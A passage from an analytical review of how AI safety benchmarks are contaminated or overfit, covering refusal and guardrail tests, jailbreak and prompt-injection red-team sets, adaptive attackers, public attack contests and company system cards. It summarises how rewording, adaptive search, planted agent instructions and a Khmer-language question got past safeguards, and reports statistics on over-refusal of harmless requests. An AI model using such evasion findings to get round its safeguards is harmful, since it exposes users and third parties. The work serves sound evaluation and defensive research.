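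One likely reason is that many of these datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless. If a classifier learns that prompts formatted like a certain dataset are always attacks, it will get the held-back prompts right for the wrong reason. Another classifier correctly identified the source dataset for up to 96.6% of prompts. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts explain the whole gap. Datasets with both harmful and harmless prompts also showed a gap, averaging 12.5 points of accuracy, and deleting 14 shortcuts that Fomin had identified barely changed the AUC.

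The overall AUC may slightly exaggerate the loss because it pools scores from different classifiers, one for each left-out dataset, as if they were on the same scale. The results for single datasets avoid this problem, and they vary widely. Leaving out one dataset lowered accuracy on it from 94.5% to 69.1%, while leaving out another lowered accuracy only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The results also depend on the underlying language model. A classifier built on a Llama model caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents, and one built on a small Qwen model caught none of them.

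Ready-made guardrails' scores differ as much between kinds of prompt as between published and new prompts. In Fomin's tests, a version of LlamaGuard caught 97% of plain harmful requests but 29% of jailbreaks. Kang and colleagues found that LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 70% of their harmful prompts about cybersecurity and under 8% of those about insecure or biased program code. They generated all of these prompts for their new benchmark, so age can't explain the 62-point difference. That difference is larger than Qwen3Guard-8B's reported drop, so differences in content alone could explain a gap of that size, though they may not be the actual cause.

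The format of a test can have a similar effect. In *UniGuard* (2026), the specialised guardrail AgentDoG did best on a test of AI agents' behaviour but did worse when it had to apply a stated policy. Another, PolicyGuard, did well on one of the policy tests but failed on the agent test. Someone who ran only one of these benchmarks might take the guardrail that did well on it for the best available.

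### Rewording published prompts

Another way to isolate the cause is to reword a harmful request without changing its meaning. If a model detects the harm, its answer should stay the same.

Golchin and Wetter had a language model reword prompts from three published sets, keeping the harmful intent but removing the openly alarming language. They then tested ten models on each set. The average attack success rate rose from 4% to 88% on AdvBench, from 11% to 79% on HarmBench and from 4% to 88% on StrongREJECT. The models' refusals evidently depend heavily on wording.

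This doesn't show that the models had trained on the benchmarks. A model that had never seen AdvBench, but had learned from other data that certain words signal danger, would react the same way. Golchin and Wetter also designed the rewording to remove the words that models react to, so their new prompts are closer to an attack than to a random sample of other ways to ask. GPT-5.1 both reworded the prompts and judged the answers, though the researchers compared its judgements with human ones. An attack success rate of 4% on the original prompts is still a poor guide to how often these models would help someone who asks more carefully.

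*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guardrail models from Meta, IBM and Google with ordinary paraphrases, which are a gentler test because they aren't written to evade guardrails. Paraphrasing an item changed its label less than 1% of the time when the guardrail had confidently labelled it safe, but 36–75% of the time when the guardrail had confidently labelled it unsafe.

The two sets of figures differ sharply, but the second is probably rough, since values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few items were in the confidently unsafe group. Some of the changes may also be corrections, because a guardrail that flagged a harmless item for one word should pass it once that word is removed.

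### Newly written twins of old benchmarks

The best-known test for contamination used arithmetic problems. GSM8K is a public set of school word problems that many developers have used to measure reasoning. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems that match the old ones in the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of people who solve them. Some models' scores fell by up to 8 points on the new problems, while the leading models' scores fell little or not at all. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that exposure to those problems was one of the causes.

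*Excess Separability* (2026) lists other possible reasons for a gap of this kind. The new problems may be harder in a way that nobody matched, or a model may have adapted to the style of the old ones without having seen them. As an easy check, the paper suggests testing whether a classifier can tell old items from new ones by superficial features alone. If it does no better than guessing, the matching has worked. Young's new prompts would almost certainly fail this check.

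Writing a matched new version of a refusal benchmark is harder than writing one of a maths benchmark, because there is no measure of harmful intent as simple as the number of steps in an arithmetic problem. The closest attempt so far is probably *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which rewrote every prompt in a 2024 benchmark that was based on government and company AI policies. It tested 14 models on both versions with the same judge, which gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

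The average score in English fell by only 0.06. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.90 to 0.91 and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.61 to 0.64, while three other models each fell by 0.02. With 670 new English prompts, chance can move a score by up to about 0.04, so these five models show no clear gap. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 fell much more, from 0.69 to 0.49 and from 0.81 to 0.62 respectively.

Two of the 14 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions, but only because a filter in front of each model blocked every prompt. Their scores therefore measure the filters rather than the models. Without these two models, the average drop is 0.07.

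*AIR-BENCH Live* says that the largest drops were among the more compliant models. This fits the scores on the new prompts, but Kimi K2 had the second-highest score on the old ones, excluding the two filtered models. Training on the old prompts or their style would produce such a drop, but so could a weakness on something that only the new prompts contain. Half of the new prompts open with an added appeal to authority, a common jailbreak technique, and some cover risks that were not in the 2024 version. The new set is therefore somewhat harder by design, so the models that lost nothing are more informative. Publication of the 2024 prompts doesn't seem to have inflated those models' scores much, if at all.

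*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found much larger changes. It used a language model to generate new harmful prompts from records of real AI incidents, and new harmless prompts that sound risky. It then compared scores on these prompts with scores on an existing collection of safety tests. The table gives the main results as percentages.

| Model | Safety score, old tests → new prompts | Harmless prompts answered, old → new |
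|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 99.3 → 99.3 | 67.2 → 67.8 |
| Phi-4 | 99.0 → 86.7 | 86.3 → 89.2 |
| GPT-120B | 98.2 → 99.4 | 72.4 → 87.3 |
| Gemma4-31B | 97.3 → 80.0 | 85.3 → 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 → 69.9 | 91.5 → 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 → 68.0 | 94.4 → 96.1 |
| Grok 4 | 97.0 → 68.6 | 88.3 → 99.6 |
| Claude-4.5 | 96.9 → 93.2 | 82.3 → 96.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.6 → 96.9 | 87.9 → 92.8 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 93.8 → 51.7 | 94.0 → 98.7 |
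| Gemma-3-1B | 93.3 → 93.8 | 84.3 → 96.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1 → 55.5 | 94.4 → 100.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2 → 85.5 | 94.6 → 99.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 → 99.1 | 79.6 → 83.9 | 

Nine of the 14 models scored lower on the new harmful prompts, some by 30 or 40 points. There were nearly 1,800 new prompts, so chance accounts for only two or three points. But Deniz and colleagues chose prompts that were difficult, that differed from the old ones, and that a separate panel of models disagreed on. Such a set will lower many scores even if nobody has trained on the old tests, so the size of the drops doesn't measure contamination. The panel included earlier Llama 3 models, which may partly explain why Llama3.3-70B fell the furthest.

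The old scores average seven tests of whether a model refuses with two tests of whether its output contains harmful language. The models' order on this average had almost no relation to their order on the new prompts (rank correlation −0.02). When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.67. The published refusal tests therefore predicted fairly well which models would do better on new prompts, although they overstated how often many of those models refuse.

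The two 2026 comparisons also give different results for particular models. GPT-4o's score fell 29 points in one and 2 in the other, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell 42 points in one and rose 3 in the other. The studies used different old prompts and different new ones, so neither model's score change is a fixed property of the model.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that has learned to refuse anything resembling a published harmful prompt may also refuse harmless requests that use the same words. The XSTest benchmark tests for this. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) gives the example of an XSTest prompt that asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

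Deniz and colleagues' results show why the over-refusal rate should be reported with the refusal rate. The three models that did best on the new harmful prompts, GPT-120B, Claude-3.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, also answered the fewest new harmless ones. Claude-3.5 declined about a third of the new harmless prompts. Gemini 3 answered every harmless prompt but responded safely to only 55.5% of the harmful ones.

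Deniz and colleagues conclude that current training methods can't separate the two kinds of request. This seems too strong, since GPT-5, Claude-4.5 and Gemma-3-1B all scored above 92% on both in the paper's table. All 14 models also answered more of the new harmless prompts than of the old ones. The new prompts may have been easier, but there is no sign here that tuning to published harmless prompts had inflated the old scores.

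Fomin's experiment gives more direct evidence that unfamiliar material can cause false alarms. One dataset contained ordinary business emails from the company Enron. When the classifier had trained on some of these emails, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. When Fomin left the whole dataset out of training, it wrongly flagged 17.4%.

A test with only harmful prompts can't detect this, and may even reward it. Fomin also used a language model as the judge and changed only its instructions. The share of hidden attacks it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The version that caught 93% would have ranked first on harmful prompts alone, but it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. The perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* have the same weakness, because the study didn't measure how many harmless requests the filters block.

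Most of the guardrail models that Kang and colleagues tested, however, missed harmful content more often than they flagged harmless content. Young's study included only ten new harmless prompts, too few to estimate over-refusal on new prompts precisely. A guardrail that passed nine of them could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Some newer benchmarks pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one, so that a model can't do well on both by reacting to the topic or to a single word. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses two of these, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest. It keeps only the harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refuses but the same model without safety training answers, up to 30 for each condition. This suits its purpose of finding where in the network refusals arise. But the subset can't be used to estimate how often the safety-trained model would refuse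 new harmful prompts, because it includes only prompts that model already refused.

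## Red-team sets and attackers who adapt

Keeping a red-team set private stops developers from training on its attacks or tuning a model to them. But every attack in a set, public or private, was written earlier, usually against a different model. A real attacker sees how the current model responds and changes approach, so a model can resist nearly everything in a hidden set and still fail against a person who keeps trying.

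If the published and hidden stored attacks in a red-team set come from the same process, any difference between their success rates against a model reflects exposure and tuning, apart from chance. A live attacker sees each response before writing the next prompt, and the share of harmful goals they reach within K attempts is usually much higher than either rate. Adaptation is only part of the reason, because the live attacker also gets K tries at each goal. It is fairer to compare the live attacker's share with the share of goals for which at least one of K stored attacks works.

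An early test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared known and new attacks using the same number of tries. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an AI agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks and measured them on the rest, so here the holdout set guarded against overfitting by the attackers.

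### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. A test that makes one attempt per goal would measure only the 1%.

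Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn that the formula may not fit attackers who adapt or requests that differ in difficulty. When requests differ in difficulty, the formula can overestimate success. Suppose half of the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half are impossible. The average is 1%, but 100 attempts at each request succeed on only 43% of them. When attackers adapt, the formula can underestimate success. If an attacker has a 1% chance on each of the first 50 attempts, then finds an approach with a 5% chance, the probability of success within 100 attempts is 95%.

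In published tests, unequal difficulty seems to matter more. CAISI repeated its attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without added safeguards.

| Test | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
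|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is close for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred, because by then attackers have achieved the easy goals and the hard ones remain. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found something similar with automated attackers that rewrote their prompts after each refusal. Most of their successes came in the first one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little. Testers therefore need to measure the success rate at the number of attempts they care about, because the rate for one attempt predicts it poorly.

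Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful response will appear to fail on about 63% of goals after 100 attempts each. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to an old model, Llama 2, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judging methods counted a success. With 100 responses per request, a keyword check counted all 50 requests as successes and a language-model judge counted 25. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, so the true number is uncertain.

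Attempts are an awkward unit for measuring an attacker's budget, since a program can make thousands overnight and a person can't. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, instead estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Of four models tested under the same conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

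### Twelve defences against adapting attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of stored and adaptive attacks. The researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model, some filter its inputs or outputs, and some run a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, in tests that used stored attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

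For each of the 12 defences, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work from automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient-based optimization and human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every item in the test.

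The table gives more detail for seven of the defences, which the researchers tested on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. "Stored" is AgentDojo's standard attack, and "adaptive" is an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, stored → adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 74 |
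| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 58 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 39 |

The GPT-5 Mini column shows how a stored test can mislead, since the undefended model has the same perfect score as every defence. The stored attack was more informative on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%, so even this simple test would have suggested that the defence did little there compared with an undefended model.

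The gap between stored and adaptive results reflects more than adaptation, because the stored test was a single well-known template and the search had hundreds of tries. When attacking filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score after each try, much like a contest entrant with hundreds of submissions to a live leaderboard. Many real attackers would see only whether the attack had worked.

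Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on extra instructions add no robustness. The table doesn't quite support this, since Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini by 28 points, and chance in the choice of 80 scenarios accounts for only about 15 of those. But results varied a lot between runs of the search, so a second run might have closed the gap. PIGuard stopped the most attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

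The study also left out one family of defences, in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted data. These defences suit only some kinds of task, but the attacks would have been bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. So the results don't show that every defence fails against an adapting attacker.

The human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. These figures compare a large crowd with one run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

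Success rates per submission are harder to interpret. Contestants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 23.8% of submissions with PromptGuard on and 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so it is more likely that different people tried the two versions or that some contestants had already found what worked.

### Public contests and the sets built from them

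Gray Swan has published results from two large public contests, both run with support from UK AISI and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the Agent Red Teaming challenge of March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where contestants could attack only by planting text in material the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer.

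| | Agent Red Teaming challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Attacks in the stored benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 |

The contests had different rules, models and contestants, so their similar success rates are a coincidence and don't measure progress between them. Comparisons within a contest are more reliable. In the Arena, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had proposed the contest, but the models appeared under random names, so contestants couldn't easily favour one company.

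In the 2025 challenge, contestants broke every model on every target behaviour. In the Arena, they made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 320 per scenario on average, and broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 30. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others or have attracted far fewer attempts.

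After the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 stored attacks on all 13 models and two more. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks transferred mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. The 44 stored attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same tendency in the 2025 challenge, and finds that models from one company tend to share weaknesses. A stored set is therefore a harder test if its attacks come from contests against resistant models.

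Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the original model. Each had entered the set after a single success against that model, and some of those successes were luck. The same selection effect makes a contest winner's score fall on new data. A stored set should therefore record how often each attack works.

Stored attacks can still be hard to resist when they are recent and well chosen. On the benchmark from the 2025 challenge, a single stored attack per behaviour broke models on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attacks, the figure was close to 100% for most models, including some not in the contest. By contrast, AI4I found that old, fixed attack templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts against each of two recent Anthropic models. Much of the reported weakness of stored sets may come from their age.

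Organisers keep the attacks private to prevent overfitting to known attacks and misuse, both mentioned in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Anyone could reuse a published attack that works. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment but only 95 of the attacks, each of which had succeeded against Qwen3 VL and failed against every closed model. They offer to run the full set on request. The participating companies receive the attacks against their own models and open-weight ones, and UK AISI and CAISI receive all of them.

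This arrangement protects against misuse better than against overfitting. Companies need the attacks to fix their models, but once a company has trained on the attacks, they are no longer a hidden set for that company.

### Combining stored sets with live attackers

A stored set takes little effort to rerun, so every version of a model can be tested on the same attacks. Dziemian and colleagues could test Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in their contest, without recruiting anyone. The stored attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage because the set included attacks chosen for having succeeded against it. But at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks were chosen this way, and even if all of them had worked again, the others would still have succeeded about 36% of the time. The newer model therefore does resist these attacks better,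 but the set can't be used to measure how it would do against attacks written for its own weaknesses.

Live attackers can look for those weaknesses, including ones that nobody thought to put in a set. In a 2026 challenge in Singapore, the government's technology and media regulator compared English and Khmer attacks on the same task (IMDA, 2026). Succeeding in English took more than an hour and 58 techniques, but in Khmer a simple question worked at once. A stored set written in English would not have revealed this weakness.

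Live testing is expensive, and its results depend on who takes part. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan's latest contest offered $300,000 and released new scenarios each week. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. A fall in attack success rates from one contest to the next could therefore mean better models or weaker contestants. Rerunning a stored set of attacks on the old and new models helps distinguish between these explanations.

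According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. Real attackers don't choose attacks at random, so the result is better evidence about the methods tested than about attackers in general.

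One way to use both kinds of test is to turn each round of live attacks into the next stored set:

1. Live attackers get a fixed budget against the current model, and the organiser records how many goals they reach.
2. The organiser reruns each successful attack several times to see how reliably it works.
3. The organiser groups attacks that share a template and divides the groups at random. The developer gets one part to work on, and the other stays hidden.
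4. The next version of the model faces both parts, and then new live attackers with the same budget.

The grouping matters because contestants reuse attacks that work. In the Arena, one person submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks covering 21 scenarios. An ordinary random split would have put near-copies in both parts.

Suppose the attacks in both parts succeeded 60% of the time against the old model. Against the new one, the attacks in the developer's part succeed 5% of the time and those in the hidden part 40%, while live attackers still reach 70% of their goals. The developer has mainly blocked the attacks it was given. If the success rate for the hidden part had also dropped to 5%, the fix would have carried over to other attacks of the same kind, and the live attackers would have succeeded by finding new kinds.

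Automated attackers make live testing cheaper, but developers can overfit to them too. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI used to harden GPT-5.6 and did not release. Such training may well make a model safer, but the attacker's falling success rate then works like a public test score. Even if the attacker writes new prompts every time, the developer has been training against the kinds of attack it tends to produce. The final test needs people or programs that the model hasn't trained against.

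## Held-out safety tests in AI companies' reports

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card or model card, which describes how it tested the model and gives some scores. A 99% refusal rate in such a report is weak evidence if the training team had worked with the same prompts for a year, and much stronger if the team had never seen them. Readers therefore need to know who wrote the test items, what the training team could see, and how many items there were, but companies disclose this unevenly.

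### What the companies disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the items in several tests relate to the model's training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) is much shorter and gives automated safety scores only as changes from the previous model. The table's Google test with hidden prompts comes from an older report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025).

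| Model | Test | How the items relate to training or earlier models | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | Internal conversations of several turns | Updated to follow new kinds of misuse | Similar to Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Internal safety tests | The company's standard set | Mixed, compared with Claude Mythos 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind) | Internal automated text tests | In use during development | 3.9 points fewer violations than Gemini 3 Flash |
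| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google DeepMind) | Internal "assurance evaluations" | Prompts hidden from the model team | Similar to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite or better |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Difficult conversations modelled on real use | Chosen because existing models handled them badly | As safe as GPT-5.6 Sol or safer |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | A fixed set of jailbreaks written by attacker models | Half come from an attacker that produced no training data | High refusal rates, with 95% intervals |
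| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Internal automated prompt injections | From GPT-Red, the kind of attacker also used in training | 99.79% resisted |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,810 prompt injections from Gray Swan's contests | External | 8.5% success within 15 attempts |

The tests in the table also differ in whether they included safeguards. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers it adds in production, while Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards switched on. Safeguards can change both refusal and over-refusal rates. Anthropic, for example, accepts that the cybersecurity classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests. These classifiers are more likely to trigger than the ones around Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

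Google's relative scores are the hardest to interpret. A drop of 3.9 points could mean that violations fell from 5% to 1.1%, a large improvement, or from 30% to 26.1%, a much smaller one. Small changes may also be due to chance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports that text violations rose by 1.17 points compared with Gemini 3.6 Flash. If the violation rate was around 5%, chance could easily produce that rise in a test with fewer than about 2,700 prompts. That threshold would be somewhat lower if both models tend to fail on the same prompts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a rise of 0.10 points, which is almost certainly too small to mean anything. Readers also can't add these changes up over several models, because Google keeps updating its prompts and automated judges.

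Google staff also read the responses that the automated judge flagged and found that nearly all the losses were either false positives or not egregious. This is reassuring about severity, but false positives alone don't explain a rise in violations. The judge also wrongly flags some of the old model's responses, so these errors should mostly cancel out in the comparison unless the new model writes more of the kind of answer that the judge wrongly flags.

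### Google's assurance evaluations

Google's assurance evaluations are the clearest case here of a private test set inside a company. Evaluators outside the model development team run them before a release. Google DeepMind gives the model team "high-level findings" but withholds the prompts so that the team doesn't overfit to them. The company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results and made the release decisions for the model.

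This arrangement stops the model team from training on the prompts, deliberately or by accident, and from tuning each new version to the hidden score, which are the two most direct problems. It also means that someone outside the model team decides which failures count.

The findings still give the team some information about the held-out prompts. Suppose the evaluators have 2,000 prompts and tell the team only whether a model is worse than, similar to or better than its predecessor in each of six policy areas. There are then 3⁶ = 729 possible reports. For a model fixed in advance, the error formula used earlier for leaderboards gives a margin of error of 3.0 points with 95% confidence. If the team reads three such reports before it finishes a fourth model, there are 729³, or about 390 million, possible sequences of reports, and the guaranteed margin grows to 7.7 points.

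That is a worst case, and the true inflation is probably far smaller, because a team can't do much with "similar on harassment" except work on harassment. The same calculation shows why the evaluators shouldn't pass on the result for each prompt. A report with that much detail has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, which makes the guarantee useless. The calculation also shows why the number of releases matters. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its reports, lists cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. At that pace, a hidden set that nobody refreshes would produce four rounds of findings in less than four months.

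A bigger leak is probably the prompts' subject matter. If the evaluators report that a model gives unsafe advice about eating disorders in Spanish, the team will write training examples about that. This is the intended use of the findings, and it makes the model safer. But suppose the hidden prompts cover ten of the twenty kinds of harm that matter, and the model starts out handling 80% of requests safely in each of the twenty. If several rounds of feedback raise that to 95% in only the ten kinds the test covers, the hidden score will be 95%, while the average over all twenty will be 87.5%. A same-source holdout wouldn't reveal the difference, because new prompts from the same evaluators would cover the same ten kinds.

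The human red teaming of Gemini 3.5 Flash worked similarly. Specialists outside the development team passed on what Google DeepMind again calls high-level findings. In both cases, outsiders have to trust Google's claim that the separation holds. Google DeepMind (2026) has since announced a pilot in which it tests a Gemini model on outside organisations' confidential benchmarks.

### Scores near 100%

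A test stops being useful for comparing models when nearly all of them pass it. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and another refuses 99.5%. With 1,000 prompts, that is 10 failures against 5, and the margin of error on the half-point difference is about 0.76 points. Reducing the margin to half a point would take roughly 2,300 prompts. With so few failures, a few wrong verdicts by the judge can also affect the results as much as the model's own behaviour.

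OpenAI describes its earlier standard refusal tests as relatively saturated and now reports Production Benchmarks, which are conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. It dropped two older prompt-injection tests for the same reason. The replacements can also become saturated. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in which a user tries to override developer or system instructions.

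Longer conversations can also make a test harder. OpenAI uses simulated users whose messages change in response to the model's answers, and counts every unsafe message instead of just the last one. In its tests on self-harm and violence, a single message typically doesn't reveal the user's intention, so the model has to infer it from the whole exchange. Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to reflect new threats, and found that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier than previous models did.

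Replacing easy items with hard ones may favour the new model. Suppose two equally safe models each give a bad answer in 5% of conversations, and half of those conversations are the same for both. If the company builds a benchmark from the older model's failures, the older model fails every item and the newer one fails half of them. The newer model appears to fail half as often, although it is no safer. OpenAI warns about this for its fixed jailbreak set, where it expects earlier models to score lower because the attackers were trying to break those models. The same caution should apply to the Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI built around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. These benchmarks are good for checking whether particular weaknesses have gone away, but not very good for measuring how much safer one model is than another.

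xAI took the opposite approach and kept its old test. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company reuses the internal refusal set from its report on Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the set as thousands of queries in several languages, which another model grades. The older report also covers jailbreaks that xAI added to the same queries. Keeping the set makes it easy to compare the two models. But the reports are eight months apart, and xAI could see its scores on the set while it was working on the later model. The set is therefore closer to a public test set than to a private one, even if nobody outside xAI has read a single item.

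A company can use new test items and still compare models if it also runs the old model on the new test. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to the report.

Results on hidden tests can also help a company decide when a public test is no longer useful. HealthBench is a public test of answers about health. On one version, HealthBench Consensus, five OpenAI models score between 95.1 and 95.6 after an adjustment for answer length, with GPT-5.5 the highest. OpenAI reports that gains on a newer test, HealthBench Professional, have predicted gains on other held-out tests much better, and recommends it for the leading models. This seems a sensible way to choose among public benchmarks, though OpenAI doesn't give the size of the correlation.

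### Two measures of the same defence

OpenAI's prompt-injection results offer a rough check on how far to trust an internal score. OpenAI both trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. On the internal test of instructions planted in outside material, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

On Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen by a similar factor of about 3.5, from 2.1% to 0.6%.

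Both tests show a real improvement, and the external one is the better guide to its size. One likely reason for the difference between the results is that the training fits GPT-Red's style of attack better than other styles. But Gray Swan also picked its attacks from contests, where people had already found what works, and the scenarios were different. Because the holdout is shifted in these ways, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from training against GPT-Red. An external set also may not be hidden, since companies in an earlier Gray Swan contest received the successful attacks on their own models.

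The fixed jailbreak set is better designed to separate these causes, because half of its prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. A model that had only learned to recognise the training attackers would do much worse on that half. But the two attackers may not be equally strong, so the gap should be compared with that of a model trained against neither. If Astra refused 98% of the prompts from the training attacker and 90% of those from the new one, and the comparison model refused 60% and 52%, both gaps would be 8 points, and the new attacker would just be stronger.

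OpenAI also held out its adaptive attackers, which change their approach over several turns, and describes them as quite different from the ones in training. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers too. The model is counted as successful for a given number of attempts only if none of those attempts gets unsafe help.

### Tests written after training

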